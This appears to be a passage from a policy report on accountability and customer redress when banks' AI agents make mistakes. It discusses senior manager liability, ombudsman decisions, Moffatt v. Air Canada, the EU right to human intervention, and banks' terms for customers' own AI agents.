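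A UK regulator has already held a manager to account over a supplier's failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, built and run by another company in its banking group, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the supplier adequately. He was liable whether or not he had caused the fault or could have repaired it.

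Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) also concludes from the FCA's recent examples that firms can't outsource responsibility to vendors or models. The bank's manager can lose their career over the change at 02:00, but the AI company that made the change has no senior manager who answers to the FCA. The Treasury can bring important suppliers under the regulators' direct oversight, and the Treasury Committee wants it to do so for major AI and cloud companies. For now, the bank's main protection is its contract, which a small bank may have little power to negotiate.

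### Careful managers or scapegoats

Mills sees personal liability as a check on firms that might pursue "growth at all costs" in a race to adopt AI. A large bank can treat a possible fine as a business expense, but its managers risk their own careers, and FCA rules forbid a firm to pay an employee's fine. By this reasoning, the head of operations will insist on testing updates because they are personally liable.

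The evidence that personal accountability improves behaviour is fairly weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, but they were talking to their own regulator. Fines have been rare, which could mean that managers have become careful or that cases are difficult to prove.

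The opposite worry is that the named person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the impact of a failure as the front of a car does in a crash. In Elish's examples, this person is usually the operator closest to the machine. At the overnight bank it would be the reviewer, who might have to explain why they took until 23:05 to act. The Senior Managers Regime offers some protection, because it directs attention to whoever decided to have only one reviewer.

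But a senior manager can be a crumple zone too. Suppose the technology department chose the model, the finance department refused to pay for a second reviewer, and the chief executive announced the launch date. The head of customer operations then formally accepted responsibility for an agent they could neither delay nor change. Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that lawyers were pressing the FCA in January to fill gaps that could leave managers "on the hook" for AI failures.

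Giving one senior manager in each firm a specific responsibility for AI would have made this problem worse. The FCA has consulted on the idea, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. Customers and regulators would always know whom to ask, but that person would answer for lending, claims and customer service while other executives ran those businesses and decided how to use AI in them. David Geale of the FCA told the Treasury Committee that a new senior manager role was unnecessary. Keeping responsibility with the head of each business seems better, because that person can usually take work away from an agent.

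Liability also makes managers careful only if being careful protects them. If they can't tell which precautions the FCA would accept, careful managers may feel as exposed as careless ones. Some will refuse to use agents even for work that agents do more safely than staff. Others will commission long documents that prove little. This is the best argument for the guidance that the Treasury Committee requested, and it applies whether or not the FCA writes a new rule.

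A bank can reduce the risk of scapegoating without waiting for the FCA. Before launch, it could record whether the named manager had the power to postpone the agent, restrict it and pay for tests. It could also record what the manager asked for and what was refused, including the second reviewer if finance turned that request down. This record would also make it harder for a manager who had asked for nothing to claim later that they were prevented from acting.

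The FCA's plans for incident reporting will test how the regime affects managers' honesty. Rusu said that firms' reports must cover significant AI failures and near misses. Suppose the reviewer stops the agent at 23:05, after it has dealt with 13 customers, and the bank corrects every date before any payment goes out. Other banks could learn a lot from that report, particularly if they use the same supplier. But the manager who files it is also telling the regulator that an untested update went live in their area. If the FCA responds first by asking about that manager's reasonable steps, the next manager may decide that an incident affecting 13 customers is not significant enough to report.

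## Redress: what a customer can do when an agent gets it wrong

An incident report may help the FCA and other banks, but it doesn't get customers their money back. Customers depend on redress, which means both the correction or compensation someone gets after being wronged and the process for getting it. They have to learn that something went wrong, reach a person who can deal with it, contest the outcome if the bank disagrees, and get the bank to put the matter right.

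Suppose one of the 100 customers in the overnight case has a £240 loan payment due on the 15th and gets her wages on the 24th. At 22:40 on the 10th, she asks the agent to move the payment to the 25th. The agent replies that it has moved the payment, but it records the date as the 15th. She spends the money on a car repair. On the 15th the bank tries to collect £240, finds too little in her account, charges her a £25 late fee and records a missed payment on the loan.

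Customers drop out at every stage, so few may get their money back even if no single rate looks alarming. To use invented rates, if the fault cost all 100 customers a fee, perhaps 80 would notice and half of those would contact the bank. If 60% of those 40 got past the agent to someone who could help, and that person agreed with three-quarters of them, 18 customers would get their money back.

### Learning that something went wrong

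The customer learns of the mistake when she is charged a late fee. Until then, she has only the agent's message, which gives the date she wanted. The bank could have sent her an automatic text generated from the account record instead of the conversation. If it had texted her on the 10th that £240 would leave her account on the 15th, she would have had five days to object.

A wrong refusal is harder to notice. If the agent tells a customer that a charge is not refundable when it is, nothing on their statement looks odd. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, argues in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that people need plain-English explanations of outcomes that AI has shaped. Such explanations help only if the customer realises there was a decision to question.

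Agents have an advantage here because the bank can trace everyone the faulty update affected. It can then refund the fees and write to all 100 customers, including those who would never have complained. Under the UK's Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm that finds it has caused foreseeable harm is also expected to take appropriate action, including redress where it is due.

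The ombudsman can settle a customer's complaint but can't set a deadline for the bank to fix the wider problem. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5671811* (2025), Barclays had agreed to change a script after a complaint, but the ombudsman would not say by when, because regulating businesses was not her role.

### Reaching a person

On the 16th, the customer tells the agent in the app that the late fee is a mistake. The agent may be able to settle this in a minute, because the transcript shows a due date of the 25th while the account shows the 15th, and the fee is within the agent's £25 refund limit. But if the agent checks only the account, it will find that the payment was due on the 15th and explain why the bank charges late fees each time she asks.

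The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) documented an earlier version of this problem in June 2023. *Chatbots in consumer finance* warned of "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and never passes the customer to a person. About 98 million people, 37% of the US population, had used a financial institution's chatbot in 2022, according to National Law Review's summary. The CFPB drew on complaints and a market review, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

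Under new leadership, the CFPB has since dropped cases, withdrawn guidance and rescinded rules, and in November 2025 it expected to run out of funding by 2026 (Bieker, Kim and Groh, *Regulatory Rollback And Lingering Limbo*, 2025). It withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The chatbot report was research and created no rules. Its main legal point, that chatbots must comply with the same consumer laws as the staff they replace, rests on statutes that the withdrawal did not change. A US customer stuck in a chatbot loop therefore has much the same rights as in 2023, but less chance that a federal agency will enforce them.

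Two financial firms have publicly reversed decisions to rely on AI for customer service. One of them, the Swedish payments company Klarna, said in February 2024 that its assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person, but kept the assistant for most enquiries.

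Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the finance workers' union said calls were rising. On 21 August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, saying it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors in its assessment.

Klarna's reversal is better evidence about service quality than Commonwealth Bank's, because Commonwealth Bank admitted only that it had misjudged how many staff it needed. However, Klarna published little data to support its explanation.

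More recent figures suggest that chatbots handle payment problems poorly, but the evidence is weak. FF News' *AI Chatbots in Banking Apps Resolve Blocked Payments Just 11%* (2026) reports on a study of ten European banking and payment apps by DECTA, a payments company. DECTA surveyed 1,506 consumers and analysed app reviews. It found that chatbots resolved 11.4% of payment issues and that half of users had to go to a human. However, people who write app reviews are often already annoyed, and a blocked payment is a hard case for a chatbot that can't unblock it.

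UK customers who get stuck with a chatbot may not receive compensation. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5645602*, a NatWest customer called the bank's chatbot, Cora, unfit for purpose and stressful to use. The ombudsman sympathised but rejected the complaint, noting that NatWest had now told the customer how to bypass Cora. Other customers still have to find the bypass themselves.

Vulnerable customers may find it harder to keep trying. Payment Expert (2026) reported a £400 award against Revolut in a dispute about gambling safeguards. The customer had made clear from the outset that he needed extra support, and the ombudsman found that Revolut gave him unhelpful advice and "passed [him] around to teams that couldn't help". In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5841626*, another Revolut customer emailed to ask for a phone call because of his vulnerability, and the reply directed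 him to the in-app chat. These cases involve the firm's support channels generally, not just its AI. A "speak to a person" button would not have solved the first one, because the person the customer reaches also needs the authority to help.

### The European right to human intervention

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) covers financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, such as online or by phone. If a firm explains a product through a chatbot, robo-adviser or similar automated tool, the customer now has the right to ask for human intervention before signing. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its aims, this should be free and available during the firm's business hours. The person must use the same language as the pre-contract information, according to Arthur Cox's *Distance marketing reforms* (2026).

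The rules have applied since 19 June 2026, although member states first have to write them into national law. Arthur Cox noted that day that Ireland had not yet published its legislation, six months after the deadline.

After the customer has signed, the right applies only in justified cases and, according to the recitals, only where it places no undue burden on the firm. The recitals' examples of justified cases include renewals, major difficulties for the consumer and questions about contract terms. A wrongly charged customer might argue that a missed payment is a major difficulty, but at 22:40 she would still have to wait for the firm to open.

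A bigger limitation is that the right is part of a rule on explaining products. The European Parliament's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* (2023) describes the rule's purpose as helping people understand how a contract affects their finances. Where another EU law has its own rules on explanations, as the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance do, that law applies instead. The directive therefore covers products without such rules, such as many savings accounts.

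Other EU laws fill some of the gaps. According to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, the consumer credit rules include a right to human intervention, and data protection law allows people to ask for human review of fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. That would cover a refused loan but might not cover a mistyped payment date. A general right to reach a person was still under discussion in February 2026, when CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* urged legislators not to make any such right too burdensome for small firms.

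### Who answers for what an agent says

Suppose the customer does reach an employee, who points out that her loan agreement gives the date as the 15th and that nobody at the bank agreed to change it. The customer then has to show that the agent's message counts as the bank's agreement to the change.

The best-known ruling on this concerns an airline. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt took the flight and applied for the reduction, and Air Canada refused.

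In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It made no difference whether a wrong statement came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result.

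The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is more famous than its legal weight justifies. Sookman (2024) considers it an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. In a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract, but that argument failed because it never produced the relevant terms. A participant in the discussion reproduced in Daly (2024) wondered whether such terms would have held up against a consumer anyway.

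A negligence claim could also be hard to win against a bank that had tested its agent thoroughly, because the bank might argue that it took reasonable care. UK customers have another argument under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. What a trader tells a consumer about a service can become a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when making a decision about that service. The overnight customer spent the £240 because the agent told her the bank would not collect the payment until the 25th, so she has a good case without proving that anyone was careless.

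The Financial Ombudsman Service can go further than a court because it decides what is fair and reasonable. It has already handled complaints about wrong answers from financial firms' chatbots. In *DRN-6062372*, a Revolut customer asked to cash in 1,119 loyalty points worth 2p each, or £22.38 in total. The chatbot valued them at £1 each and confirmed a refund of £1,119, but later corrected itself. The customer then asked for a human, who told him that the £1,119 was on its way.

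The ombudsman did not make Revolut pay the £1,119. He aimed to put the customer in the position the customer would have been in if Revolut had given the correct figure, £22.38. Revolut had given that figure four days earlier, and the ombudsman thought the customer probably knew the larger one was wrong. But he raised the compensation from £50 to £100 because Revolut had misled the customer several times in a day and the customer had described the effect on his health.

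Moffatt's tribunal used the same principle and seemingly reached the opposite result. This is probably because, given a correct answer, Moffatt could have applied for the lower fare before flying, whereas the Revolut customer could never have turned his points into £1,119. By that test, the overnight customer is closer to Moffatt. Moving her payment by ten days was within the agent's limits, so without the fault she would have had the later date and no fee.

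### Contesting the outcome and getting it put right

Moffatt had kept a screenshot. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5841033*, a Santander customer complained that he couldn't get help from a chatbot or an automated phone menu. Santander had no record of either conversation, because it kept chats only when customers had logged in and recorded calls only once a person answered. The ombudsman accepted the customer's account but rejected the complaint, partly because the customer had hung up after three and a half minutes. A bank may therefore keep no transcript of chats with customers who can't log in, who may be the ones most in need of help.

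The overnight customer was logged in, so the bank has a complete record that supports her. She needs a copy of it, and whoever decides her complaint needs to read the conversation, not just the account history or the agent's summary.

An agent can also weaken a complaint by putting it in the wrong category. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5240009*, Nationwide argued that it had simply processed the reason a customer chose from an online menu when she disputed a card payment. The menu had options for missing and faulty goods but none for a service that differed from its description, and the ombudsman rejected Nationwide's argument. A conversational agent should do better than a menu because customers can explain the problem in their own words. But if the agent files a complaint under "late fee query", the bank's staff may check only whether the fee was correct for a late payment.

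Customers increasingly use AI themselves when they complain. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* advises that chatbots can help people express a complaint clearly but sometimes invent laws to support it.

If the bank accepts the complaint, an older Financial Ombudsman Service decision suggests what the customer could expect. *DRN-3776702* concerned a missed payment at Klarna and did not involve AI. Klarna had to remove any resulting late fee, or refund it with 8% simple yearly interest, and pay £150 in compensation. On a £25 fee refunded after 30 days, the interest is 16p. The overnight customer will probably care more about the missed-payment record, which could affect her next application for credit. A refund does not correct the record, so someone has to do that separately.

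An agent could refund the £25 fee within seconds of finding the mistake, which would be clearly better for the customer than waiting weeks for a letter. But it could also offer her £35 "in full and final settlement" at 07:00, before she knows about the missed-payment record. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6055840*, a firm argued that a customer who had accepted £100 could not ask for more, and the ombudsman disagreed. Many customers would not know about that decision and would not ask for more. The bank can avoid this problem by refunding the fee without conditions and leaving the complaint open.

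### What the Consumer Duty asks, and the limits of consent

Two parts of the Consumer Duty are directly relevant to agents. The consumer understanding rules require a firm to communicate in a way that helps customers make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. If an agent gives a customer the wrong date for a payment, the customer can't make an informed decision, however clear the message is. The consumer support rules require firms to meet customers' needs, including those of vulnerable people, without putting unreasonable barriers in the way of a complaint.

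The Duty does not give every customer a right to speak to a human. A bank could meet it with an agent that reliably corrects mistakes and detects when it can't. But a bank would find it difficult to defend an agent that can open a loan at 23:00 but can't register a complaint about that loan until Monday.

Mills considers the Duty a sound basis for regulating AI, but expects consent and redress to become harder questions as agents act more continuously. Most financial consent is designed for single events, such as signing a loan agreement or confirming a payment. Suppose a customer agrees in January to let her bank's agent move cash it forecasts she can spare, up to £200 a month, into a savings account with a notice period. In May her employer cuts her hours. In June the agent, now running on a newer model, moves another £200, and she can't get it back in time to pay the rent.

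She did agree, and the transfer was within the limit. But in January she didn't know what would happen in May, and she probably couldn't have said what the agent would count as spare. If the bank uses that one tap to dismiss any later complaint, it makes her responsible for its own software's judgements.

Asking the customer to approve every transfer would turn the service back into a reminder. The bank could instead let her consent expire after six months, and ask again when her income falls or the agent gains a new power. It could also tell her about each transfer and let her reverse it within a few days. This probably protects her more than renewing consent, since people tend to tap "agree" on renewals without reading them. To allow reversals, the bank would have to choose a savings account without a notice period or hold the money until the few days have passed.

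### When the agent belongs to the customer

If a customer uses her own agent, the bank can say that whatever the agent did was on her instructions. Several large US firms took positions on this in October 2026, soon after Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse. The law firm Hunton lists the changes.

| Firm | Position on customers' own agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them from acting inside accounts. From 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access also authorises everything it does |
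| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money |
| Citigroup | Does not let them log in or transact on its platforms |
| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's own risk. Terms effective 24 November 2026 treat all their transactions as authorised by the customer |

The firms have good security reasons. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank, has the same permissions and leaves no separate audit trail. They also have a commercial reason, because such agents could move idle balances to accounts that pay more interest. Hunton cites one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

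Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a $300 bill and it pays $3,000. If the agent belongs to the bank, the bank has carried out her instruction wrongly and should correct it. If she uses her own agent at Wells Fargo, she authorised the $3,000 under the bank's terms. The mistake and the loss are the same, but the bank chose, tested and limited only its own agent. It makes some sense to hold whoever controls an agent responsible for its mistakes, although a customer controls Muse much less than a bank controls its own system. She may have a claim against the technology company, but National Law Review describes the division of responsibility between customer, platform and financial firm as one of the most difficult open questions about such agents.

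Whether the bank's terms would hold also depends on the law. In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, and a customer can't sign that protection away. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised under the Act if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person could no longer make transfers. If courts treat an AI agent like a person given access, Wells Fargo's terms mostly match how the Act would treat an agent's honest mistake.

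The terms go further than the statute in other situations. If the customer tells the bank on Monday to stop accepting her agent's instructions and the bank still sends money on the agent's instruction on Tuesday, a clause calling the transfer authorised should not defeat her claim. The same probably applies if a thief takes over the agent. The case is harder if nobody has taken over the agent but hidden text on a web page causes it to pay a fraudster. According to Hunton, regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

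Redress in the UK also depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6141024* restates the starting point that a bank must promptly carry out payments its customer has authorised, and should not question whether they are wise. But it isn't always obvious whether a customer has authorised a payment. In CIFO's *Unauthorised payments following OTP scam* (2025), the Channel Islands' ombudsman made a bank refund a couple who had been tricked into sharing a one-time passcode, because sharing it did not automatically mean they had authorised the payments. In Australia, Mondaq's *Scam lessons from AFCA* warns firms not to rely solely on contract terms, because the country's financial complaints body also considers whether a firm acted fairly.

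Customers who take financial advice from a general-purpose AI tool may have no ombudsman to complain to. Mills found that about 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise the formal routes to recourse will not apply. If the overnight customer's own assistant had misread the date and told her the payment would leave on the 25th, the bank would have collected £240 on the correct day, and she would have had to pay the £25 fee.
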